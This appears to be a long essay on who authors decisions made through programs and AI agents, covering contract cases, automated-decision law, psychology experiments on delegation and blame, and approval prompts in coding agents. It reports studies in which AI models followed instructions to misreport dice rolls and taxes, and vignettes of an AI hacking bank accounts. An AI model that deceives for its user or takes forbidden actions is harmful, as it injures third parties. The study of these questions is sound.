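In some disputes the court has to determine what a party was thinking, which is difficult when programs made the contract. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using a program written mostly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could then no longer fetch prices from other exchanges. That program had placed about 98 per cent of the orders that kept the market going, so offers became scarce. Quoine's platform automatically checked whether customers could repay their loans, and the shortage of offers made it seem that two of them couldn't. On 19 April the platform automatically bought ether, the currency they had borrowed, at the best price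 available.

The best price available was ten bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. Boonen had set B2C2's program to use that price whenever it had too little information. In thirteen trades, the two customers bought about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term. Here no person on either side knew about the trades until they were over. Quoine suggested asking what the parties would have known if they had met on a trading floor. Four of the five judges thought this artificial, because the traders had agreed to let programs make their contracts and had not negotiated a chance to check them.

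The majority looked instead at the programmer, Boonen. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, so whatever B2C2's program did resulted from choices he had made. The majority asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and had meant to profit from that mistake. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also count. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect his company, and had not thought anyone was likely to accept it. The Court of Appeal agreed, and Quoine lost on the contract claim. The majority added that the customers had been mistaken about how reliable the platform was, not about a term of the contract.

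Lord Mance dissented and would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have thought if he had known what was happening. Such a person would clearly have thought the system had failed, because when Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown".

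I think Lord Mance gives the better account of what the parties wanted, because nobody had decided to buy ether at 250 times its price. The majority did not deny this, but they were deciding who should bear the loss when people have chosen to trade without checking each transaction. The two customers were the buyers in law, but it would be strange to call the purchases their own acts in any fuller sense.

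The test may not suit AI agents. The trial judge left open what to do when a program "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". In case B, the people who built the program have never heard of the flat, so asking what they knew about the damp would be pointless. However, the majority also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program, and the court treats someone who deliberately ignores the obvious as knowing it. On that approach, the evasive seller's plan not to look would not help her.

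### The UN's model law

In July 2024 the UN's commission on trade law adopted a template for national laws on contracts made by computer, and published it with a commentary as UNCITRAL (2025). It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract merely because no human reviewed what the system did. Article 7 attributes the system's actions as the parties have agreed or, without an agreement, to the person who used the system to carry them out. Under Article 7, a court also can't deny attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

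The commentary describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". A court would identify a system's user by looking at who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user needn't know about the system's individual operations, and her state of mind is irrelevant. This is a very pure case of standing as principal, which the commentary distinguishes from liability, which other laws decide.

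The drafters considered adding a rule about what a user intends or knows. One suggestion was to infer intent or knowledge from the system's design and the circumstances of its use. They left the matter to judges because national laws differ so much.

Under the optional Article 8, the other party can't rely on a system's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user didn't expect it. This wouldn't help the honest seller, because the buyer had no reason to suspect that the reply left anything out. It might have helped Quoine's customers, who could hardly have expected such a price. Boonen realised at once that something had gone wrong, but only after the trades. Article 8 doesn't specify when the other party must have known, so the disagreement between Lord Mance and his colleagues could arise again.

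### When a score is the decision

A bank that buys shares by computer is bound by the purchase even if nobody at the bank thought about it. Different rules apply when it uses a computer to refuse someone a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, including when the person explicitly consents.

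In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, had to rule on what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a debt and gives lenders the resulting score. A bank had refused OQ a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

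The court disagreed. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* reports that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasons. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, people would have lost the protection of Article 22, because the bank could say its staff had made the decision and the agency could deny having made one.

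According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for it.

The loan officer in such a bank is in much the same position as the reviewer in case C. She has the authority to lend, and her name may be on the letter, but if she refuses everyone with a low score, the court treats the score itself as the decision. It doesn't follow that SCHUFA is the moral author of the refusal. The agency didn't choose to refuse anybody, and the court's purpose was to protect borrowers, not to say whose act the refusal was. If an officer regularly lent to people with low scores after talking to them, the score would no longer be decisive, and a refusal would be hers in a way it wasn't before.

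### Meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new rules as more permissive. Organisations can now let a machine make serious decisions about people in many more situations, though the rules remain stricter for decisions that use sensitive information such as medical records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them give their side, ask for a human to intervene and contest the outcome.

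These safeguards apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, which the Act defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, as credit scoring does.

On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment employers* says employers need to show that a human was actively and genuinely involved before the decision took effect and had the authority to change the outcome.

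Suppose the reviewer in case C is checking job applications that a program has recommended rejecting. He can overrule the program, and nothing happens until he clicks, so he has the right authority at the right time. But if he looks at each application for three seconds and always agrees, his involvement isn't active or genuine, and the employer has to treat the rejections as decisions made by the program. His approval doesn't change the applicants' legal rights, although an equally thoughtless click on an order for office chairs would commit the company to paying for them.

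The ICO spoke to more than thirty employers about recruitment and found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making in recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published in draft in May, also mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

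Calling a decision solely automated means only that no human gave the applicant the kind of consideration the law refers to. A human can still be responsible for the decision, since the employer must still provide the safeguards and someone there chose the program.

### Who is owed a decision

One explanation for the difference between the chairs and the job applicants is that contract law mostly decides who bears a risk. The supplier of the chairs wants to be paid and doesn't care whether the buyer thought hard about them. He can't see how the buyer's system works, but the buyer can test it, limit what it spends or insure against its mistakes. If the order depended on what the buyer had been thinking, the supplier couldn't tell whether it was binding. He needs only what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules.

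The job applicant's position is different because she has a claim to someone's judgement. So do citizens when a bill reaches the President, since the Constitution gives the decision to the person they elected, not to the staff. If a thoughtless approval were enough in these cases, people would not get the judgement the rule was meant to give them.

If this explanation is right, a person who is owed a judgement should often be able to waive it. The GDPR lets people consent to an automated decision, and the British reform goes further in the same direction. The regulator, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets Expectations for ADM in Recruitment*, describes the change as one from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Under the reform, an applicant who doesn't care whether a human reads her form need do nothing. But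 no single citizen can excuse the President from deciding, because the decision is owed to all citizens.

Wills are harder to explain in this way, because nobody is owed the judgement of the person making one. A niece who hopes to inherit her uncle's house has no right to have him consider her. Yet the English Statute of Frauds of 1677, which the Office of Legal Counsel discusses, was stricter about wills than about contracts. An authorised agent could sign a contract for the sale of land, but a man leaving the same land in his will had to sign it himself or have another person sign "in his presence and by his expresse directions", before three or four witnesses. That is also stricter than the rule for Presidents, who can be abroad when the autopen signs.

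The need for proof explains only part of the rule. A living man can protest that he never authorised a sale, but the person who made a will is dead by the time it is read. This explains why the law requires witnesses, and partly why it insists on presence. But if proof were the rule's only purpose, a reliable recording of the man telling his lawyer to "leave the house to whoever you think best, and sign for me" should be as good as a will. The recording would prove that he said this, but not that he had chosen an heir.

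A better explanation may be that a will has nothing to support it except the choice of the person who made it. When a buyer's decision turns out to be empty, the seller has usually relied on the contract, which is a reason to enforce it anyway. The niece has given nothing in exchange for the house, so if her uncle didn't choose to leave it to her, there is no reason she should have it.

The law can therefore require a real decision even where nobody is owed one, if nothing else could justify the result. Suppose an old man tells an AI agent to "deal with my things sensibly" and falls asleep. If the agent sells his car to a stranger, he may well have to hand it over, but the statute of 1677 would have given no effect to a will the agent signed leaving his land to the same stranger.

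## Experiments on people who delegate and on people who judge them

A court can rarely find out directly what someone had in mind when she approved an action. Psychologists can't observe this directly either, but they can have hundreds of people delegate the same act, vary who or what carries it out, and compare what the delegators do, how they feel about it and how others react.

A person may feel that something was her doing, others may judge that it was, and it may in fact have been, but any of these can be true without the others. A football fan may feel that his lucky scarf won the match, and a hired killer may feel nothing as he pulls the trigger. Experiments can provide good evidence of what people knew and chose when they delegated, and of whether blame depends on anything that should affect it. They can't measure actual authorship, because people who agree about everything that happened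 can still disagree about what authorship requires.

### Measuring the feeling of being in charge

The sense of agency is the feeling of bringing something about. Researchers often measure it indirectly, because people asked to rate their own may give whatever answer makes them look good. If you press a key and a tone follows half a second later, you will probably judge the delay to be shorter than if a magnetic pulse to your brain had made your finger move. Psychologists call this apparent shortening of the time between a voluntary action and its result intentional binding. They usually take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

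*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used this measure to study automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the next level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also set the heading, so the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level the participant only watched. Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds after the new heading was engaged, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the participant estimated the delay. After every nine trials, participants also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly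 they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

The estimates got longer and the ratings got lower with each step up in automation. The participant pressed the same button at the first three levels, so the differences between those levels must have come from what happened before the press. Someone who only pressed the button felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre than someone who had chosen the heading first. The person who only pressed the button was in much the same position as the reviewer in case C.

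That feeling was accurate, because the computer had done most of the work. If the button-presser was less fully the author of the manoeuvre, it was because she hadn't chosen the heading. Feeling proud of the manoeuvre wouldn't have made her any more its author. The sample was very small, and automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay.

People's sense of agency could still affect what they do next. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that operators who have lost it are less able to take over when the automation fails. If that is right, an employer who wants careful reviewers has a reason to give them more to do than press a button.

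### Giving orders to people and robots

People who act under orders tend to feel less in charge of what they do. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) examined whether the sense of being in charge passes to the person who gives the orders. They tested thirty-six women in groups of three, and each woman took a turn as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided sixty times whether to press a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents, while the commander only watched. In the other condition, the commander told the agent what to do each time, and both earned the money. A tone followed each key press, and the commander and agent each estimated the delay between the two.

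The agents' estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed. The commanders' estimates averaged 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. By this measure, the agents lost some of their sense of agency under orders, but the commanders didn't gain any.

When the experimenters asked the women how responsible they had felt, commanders claimed nearly as much responsibility as free agents, who had chosen and pressed the key themselves. The ratings averaged about 82 per cent for commanders, 89 per cent for free agents and 41 per cent for agents under orders.

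The commanders in the first experiment spoke their orders, and they may have shown little binding because they hadn't pressed a key. In a second experiment, with thirty-three women, the commander pressed a key and her order appeared on the agent's screen. She then estimated the delay between her key press and the tone. Sometimes the agent had to obey, sometimes the computer scrambled the order at random, and sometimes the agent could ignore it. After a correction for the actual delays, the commanders' estimates didn't differ significantly between these conditions. Their ratings did differ significantly, averaging 90 per cent when the agent had to obey, 64 per cent when the computer scrambled the orders and 42 per cent when the agent could ignore them.

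Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may report feeling responsible because they know they should. That is possible, but the commanders' ratings also matched how much power they had over the shocks. A commander doesn't decide whether the victim gets a shock if a computer has scrambled her order or if her agent can ignore her.

The commanders' behaviour is harder to interpret. In the first experiment the women gave slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents, 31.6 against 29.2 out of sixty. In the second they gave fewer, 31.3 against 36.3. Caspar and colleagues suspect this was because the victim in the second experiment couldn't see the commander's orders, so an agent who chose to give a shock could let the victim think she was only obeying. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it would fit the evasive seller, who also chose an arrangement that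 hid her part in what happened.

In a later study, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants again ordered shocks for money. In one condition a person carried out the orders, and in another a simple robot pressed whichever button the participant had chosen. In a third, the participant only passed the experimenter's orders on to a human agent.

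| Who decided and who pressed the button | Felt responsibility, first study (40 people) | Felt responsibility, second study (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant decided, human pressed | 81% | 76% |
| Participant decided, robot pressed | 82% | 86% |
| Experimenter decided, human pressed | 56% | 56% |

Participants ordered almost exactly as many shocks through the robot as through the person, about twenty-four out of sixty in the first study and twenty-two or twenty-three in the second. In the second study they felt more responsible when they used the robot, which makes sense because they had nobody to share the decision with. Criminal law similarly distinguishes the man who hires a thief from the man who programs a drone to steal. But the robot in this experiment made no choices, so the result applies more readily to the gun in case A than to the program in case B.

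### What binding measures

The second of these robot studies also measured binding, with usable estimates from twenty-eight people. Binding didn't differ between any of the three conditions, even though people who decided on the shocks felt far more responsible than people who passed on someone else's orders. This is strange if binding measures the feeling of being an author.

One explanation is that binding partly reflects what people believe about causes. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the flight experiment this way, concluding that automation weakened both people's perception of a causal link between the action and its effect and their sense of agency. A commander may likewise show little binding because someone else pressed the last button, even though she knows that she decided on the shock. Binding would then be evidence about the weakest sense of "responsible",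 in which extreme heat can be responsible for an engine failure.

There are technical doubts too. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that the commanders in their second experiment judged longer and more variable delays than the agents did, because each delay included the agent's reaction time. They also note that studies disagree about whether binding gets stronger or weaker as delays increase.

Even a perfect measure of the feeling wouldn't establish whose act the shock was. A commander who orders a painful shock for five cents and feels nothing is just as much its author, and most people would think worse of her for feeling nothing.

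### Getting a machine to cheat

People may be less uncomfortable letting a machine lie for them than lying themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard game. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant would earn 35 cents, while someone who reported a six every time would earn 60.

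In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

| Method | How a participant could cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Enter a number higher than the roll | 95% |
| Writing rules | Tell the program to report, say, a six whenever it sees a three | About 75% |
| Choosing examples | Train the program on data in which the reports were too high | About 50% |
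| Setting a goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" and towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the three delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did so, whichever method they had, and they were about as dishonest as the people in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think examples and goals make cheating easier because a person can get the machine to cheat without telling it to. They hadn't expected honesty to fall when people wrote rules, since a false rule is as explicit as a false report.

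The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Someone who disliked extreme answers and stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported, but a dial left near the middle would have raised those numbers too. The result for the rules doesn't have this problem, because a participant had to write down a false number to cheat, and honesty still fell from 95 to about 75 per cent.

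The people who cheated through the program seem to have chosen to cheat. When a separate group of participants looked at the example data, their most common predictions of what the program would do were correct. The choice is clearer still for participants who set the dial to "maximize profit", because once a die has landed, the only way to make more money from it is to misreport the roll. Such a participant picked the setting that produced the most misreporting, even though she could truthfully say that she had never told the program to lie.

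The seller's instruction in case B is more ambiguous. There are many honest ways to get a good price for a flat, such as advertising it widely or waiting for a better offer, so "Get the best price" is weak evidence that a seller wanted to deceive anyone. We need to know what else she knew and hoped for.

The dial was assigned at random, so many of those who cheated with it would presumably have told the truth if they had reported the number themselves. They are still responsible for lying, even though a different screen would have prevented it, because the dial let them choose accuracy and only spared them the discomfort of entering a false number. Someone who moved the dial one notch without thinking of it as cheating has a better excuse, since she may not have understood what she was choosing. Whoever designs such a dial for real use is also at fault, much like the manager who designed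 the queue in case C.

### Machines that don't refuse

A human agent can refuse a dishonest request. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary English for a human agent and for an AI model playing the die game. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the writers didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people. Another 975 participants then acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed their instructions.

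In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 per cent tax on whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. This time they did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85 per cent.

The agents' behaviour differed much more than the requests they received. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax task. The result was the same when the experimenters gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so these percentages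 are a poor guide to current systems.

The models also cheated less when the experimenters added a warning. A general reminder about fairness had a limited effect on most of them. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, but a supplier can't write a ban in advance for every kind of lie a customer might want.

A human agent might refuse to carry out a dishonest plan, so a principal who uses a machine because it won't refuse has deliberately removed an obstacle. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants could choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they chose completely dishonest machines more readily than completely dishonest people. Someone who picks an agent because it has misreported rolls before can hardly deny responsibility when it does so again.

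People also use human agents in this way. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that participants who had to delegate a decision about sharing money tended to choose whoever would give away the least. But the same paper found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Delegating to a machine therefore doesn't always make people behave worse, and the effect may depend on whether the task rewards cheating or cooperation.

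### Blame when a person stands in between

Economists can measure blame by letting people punish someone who has shared money unfairly. In the experiments in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), participants could divide money fairly, divide it unfairly or delegate the choice to another person. The punishments showed that delegating shifted responsibility in other people's eyes, and the prospect of shifting it was a strong motive for delegating. *Shifting the Blame* also proposes a simple measure of responsibility, which predicted punishment better than theories based on a dislike of inequality or a wish to return unkindness.

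Some of this shift may be justified. If the second person could have divided the money fairly and didn't, the unfair division was her choice, just as the shooting was Smith's when Jones got him to shoot Clifford. But the first person may have delegated because she expected that choice and wanted someone else to take the blame.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a shift in punishment that is harder to defend. Players could keep money from a poorer player, and a third party could punish them for it. Each participant played four rounds, one in each of the game's four roles. Third parties punished less when an intermediary was involved, even if the intermediary was completely passive, and even though using one left the poorest player with less. Coffman attributes this to the extra distance between the wrongdoer and the result. People also rewarded charitable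 gifts less when the gifts went through an intermediary.

A passive intermediary decides nothing, so no other choice could explain the harm. The player who kept the money did so just as deliberately, and the poorest player was worse off. The courts in the spring-gun cases were right to resist this leniency, because if distance were an excuse, the owner in case A could reduce his blame by tying a longer string to the trigger.

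Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that when the first player delegated to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, the intermediary received more punishment, and the first player less, than when the first player chose one directly. The intermediary didn't receive this extra punishment when she could only start a random draw between the two. Observers apparently blame people for making a choice, and don't always consider whether they had a decent option. An AI agent that compares several methods before it acts might draw blame away from its user for the same reason.

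### Blame when an AI chooses the means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. Its user, Henry Brown, wants money for a political campaign. In one version, he tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. In another, he tells it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack the bank. In a third, he only mentions his political plans, and the AI decides for itself to seek money and power. About 160 people each read one version and rated Henry and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

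| Version | Henry as cause | AI as cause | Blame for Henry | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry set the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Henry set the goal, the AI chose the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Observers cared whether Henry had chosen the hacking. When he ordered it, they considered him the main cause, although the AI carried it out. The law treats someone who acts through a drone or an unwitting child the same way. When he named only the goal, his blame rating dropped from 87 to 50. This drop is also reasonable, because an innocent request for money deserves less blame than an order to rob a bank.

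The bottom row is much stranger. Observers blamed Henry as much when he had asked for nothing as when he had told the AI to make money quickly. He can't have been the author of a robbery that he neither ordered nor had any apparent reason to expect. Perhaps people who are asked to rate someone's blame are reluctant to choose a number close to zero.

Carro and Lagnado then had another 160 people read versions in which Henry and the AI swapped roles. When the AI told Henry to hack the bank and he did, observers rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. When it told him only to make money and he thought of the hacking himself, the ratings were 94 for him and 26 for the AI. When a human rather than an AI chose the criminal method, observers therefore blamed the chooser more and whoever had set the goal less. This roughly fits Hart and Honoré's rule about free human acts. But none of the versions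 had humans in both roles, so we can't tell how much of the AI's low score was due to its being a machine.

In two further studies, Henry's ratings fell for reasons that had little to do with him. One study added a developer who had failed to test the AI's security properly, and mentioned that Henry had gone grocery shopping while the AI was working. His blame rating was 36, compared with 50 in the earlier study, even though leaving the AI unsupervised should, if anything, have made him look worse. Observers considered the developer at least as much a cause as the AI.

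The other study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Henry gave the same vague instruction as before, but his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 and his blame rating from 50 to 28. If describing an AI in more detail can roughly halve a person's apparent part in a harm, a company could make its customers look less responsible by describing the parts of its product.

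Carro and Lagnado say their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI had chosen the means. But Matthias argued that holding anyone responsible in such cases would be unjust, not that people wouldn't do it. A legislator may need opinion surveys to learn whom the public will blame, but surveys can't show that the blame is fair.

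### Overseers with only one option

In *Don't blame me*, published in February 2026, Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 participants watch videos from an autonomous delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times, for instance in bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from throughout the experiment, depending on the participant. On the last flight every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

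People who had only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the AI's developer didn't change significantly. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI itself didn't change either, but the results include a significant change.

People with a single option also made faster and better decisions, because the only action the AI left them on the first nine flights was the right one. A company that wants fewer crashes may therefore have good reason to give its overseers only one button to press, but it shouldn't then expect them to take the blame when pressing it is the wrong action.

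Even these participants could reject the action, but people in all four groups rejected everything in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. The reviewer in case C has a more meaningful choice, because rejecting the deletion would have kept the records safe. But he sees far more than ten requests, so a trial of approval prompts is a better test of how people behave over a long day.

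Other research suggests that the sense of agency changes more gradually. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which it was weakest when people had one option, stronger with a medium number and strongest with the most. In the flight simulator, too, each increase in automation weakened it. The results may differ because of the questions asked, since a person can feel less in control with two options than with six and still accept that the decision was hers. Two good options are probably better for authorship than six options of which four are absurd.

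### Where delegators and observers disagree

The two groups of studies largely agree that people hold whoever specified an act responsible for it, even when a machine carries it out. People who ordered shocks through a robot felt highly responsible for them, and observers put most of the blame on Henry when he told the AI to hack the bank.

Agents and observers disagree about people who follow instructions. Agents who gave shocks under orders rated their own responsibility at about 40 per cent, but observers rated Henry's blame at 87 out of 100 when he hacked the bank on an AI's instructions. The situations differed, since the experimenters had asked the agents to obey and the victims had agreed to take part, whereas nobody had to obey the AI. Still, the reviewer in case C could be blamed more than he expects. He may feel that he is only letting through what the system has proposed, while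 the customers whose records he deletes think he could have refused.

Passing a decision to another person also seems to reduce blame more than it reduces felt responsibility. Commanders in the first shock experiment rated themselves almost as responsible as people who pressed the key, and the difference was not significant. Outsiders in the economic games, however, punished people less for acting through someone else. If the commanders answered honestly, people who delegate may sometimes understand what they have done better than those who judge them.

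Vague instructions are a greater worry, because they make it easier for people to cheat and observers blame those people less. But the observers' leniency towards Henry was probably fair, since nothing in the story suggested that he expected a crime when he asked for money. The participants who turned the dial to "maximize profit" had no such excuse. An experimenter could test whether observers recognise this difference by adding that Henry had guessed what the AI would do and had kept his request vague to avoid asking for it. He would then be like the evasive seller, and should get about as much blame as the Henry who explicitly ordered the hacking.

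## What approval looks like in working systems

The people in the drone experiment had to make ten decisions. A programmer using an AI coding agent may have to make hundreds in a day, because the agent needs her approval before it runs a command on her computer. Most commands are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but a few could destroy a week's work or send passwords to a stranger.

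Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before acting.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, as with the reviewer in case C, so Anthropic also ran a trial. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to use the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

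Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automatic check for many customers, and it told them they would get more done with fewer interruptions. The trial also differed from real work. The testers had no projects of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than usual, but they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful.

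With so many testers, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the average by more than about two percentage points. The fall over a session is harder to interpret, because testers who got through fifty requests may have been fast clickers from the start, and some of the fall may reflect this and not tiredness. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so a few of the 143 may have been refusing more or less at random.

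### How much an approval tells us

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that people approve 97 per cent of the safe ones and 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones. They would approve 9,603 safe commands and about 86 dangerous ones. Dangerous commands would therefore make up 1 per cent of all commands and about 0.9 per cent of approved ones (86 of 9,689).

The table repeats the calculation for reviewers who refuse more or fewer of the dangerous commands. All of them approve 97 per cent of the safe ones.

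| Dangerous commands refused | Dangerous commands that run, out of 100 | Share of approved commands that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (refusing at random) | 97 | 1.00% |
| 5% (testers after fifty requests) | 95 | 0.98% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 86 | 0.89% |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 83 | 0.86% |
| 90% (an imaginary careful reviewer) | 10 | 0.10% |

These numbers are only a rough guide, because the rates come from different groups. The 97 per cent is for ordinary users and covers all their requests, including any dangerous ones, while the 86.4 per cent is for paid testers. If people protecting their own projects stopped half of the dangerous commands, the share of approved commands that are dangerous would fall to about 0.5 per cent. I assumed the 1 per cent, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864/0.97,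 or about 0.89, whatever the starting rate.

An investigator who finds "approved" next to a command that wiped a disk learns very little about what the approver thought of it, because most people would have approved it.

### Plans and single steps

People reject plans thirteen times as often as commands, but this may be because they find more wrong with plans. A user might send a plan back for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, and asking for another takes little effort. Plans also tend to come before the work starts, when she is fresh. The two rejection rates therefore don't measure attention directly.

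Still, the contrast suggests that many people decide when they look at the plan. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, such as replacing the login page, whereas a command may be a line of code she would have to work out. Herzog's proofreader had the same trouble keeping the larger task in view while struggling with bibliography fields.

People also make decisions when they change the agent's settings. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. A user who turns them off has at least chosen how much to trust the agent, while someone who clicks "yes" four hundred times from habit may not have.

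Suppose a user approves a plan to clear out old test data. An hour later the agent asks to run a command that would delete the live customer database, and she clicks "yes" without reading it. The plan she had thought about didn't include this deletion, and she didn't think about the deletion when she approved it. Like the bored reviewer in case C, she is at fault for not reading. But the two approvals, even taken together, don't make her the author of destroying the customer data, because she never decided to do it.

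Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the figure doesn't measure how common such harm is in ordinary use.

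If approving an action is to make the user its moral author, the approvals that matter most are those given to a plan specific enough to rule some actions out. A request to approve a single step could still matter if such requests were rare and the step were outside the plan, because the user would then have a reason to stop and read it.

### Cigna's doctors

The programmer who clicks "yes" is mostly risking her own files. In other systems the person approving decides what happens to strangers.

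In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test because his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors signed the letter.

In March 2023, two American news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, published an investigation into the system behind that letter. A computer checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. It sent the mismatches to the company's doctors, who refused them in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about a hundred hours in total.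 The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about forty hours at the average speed.

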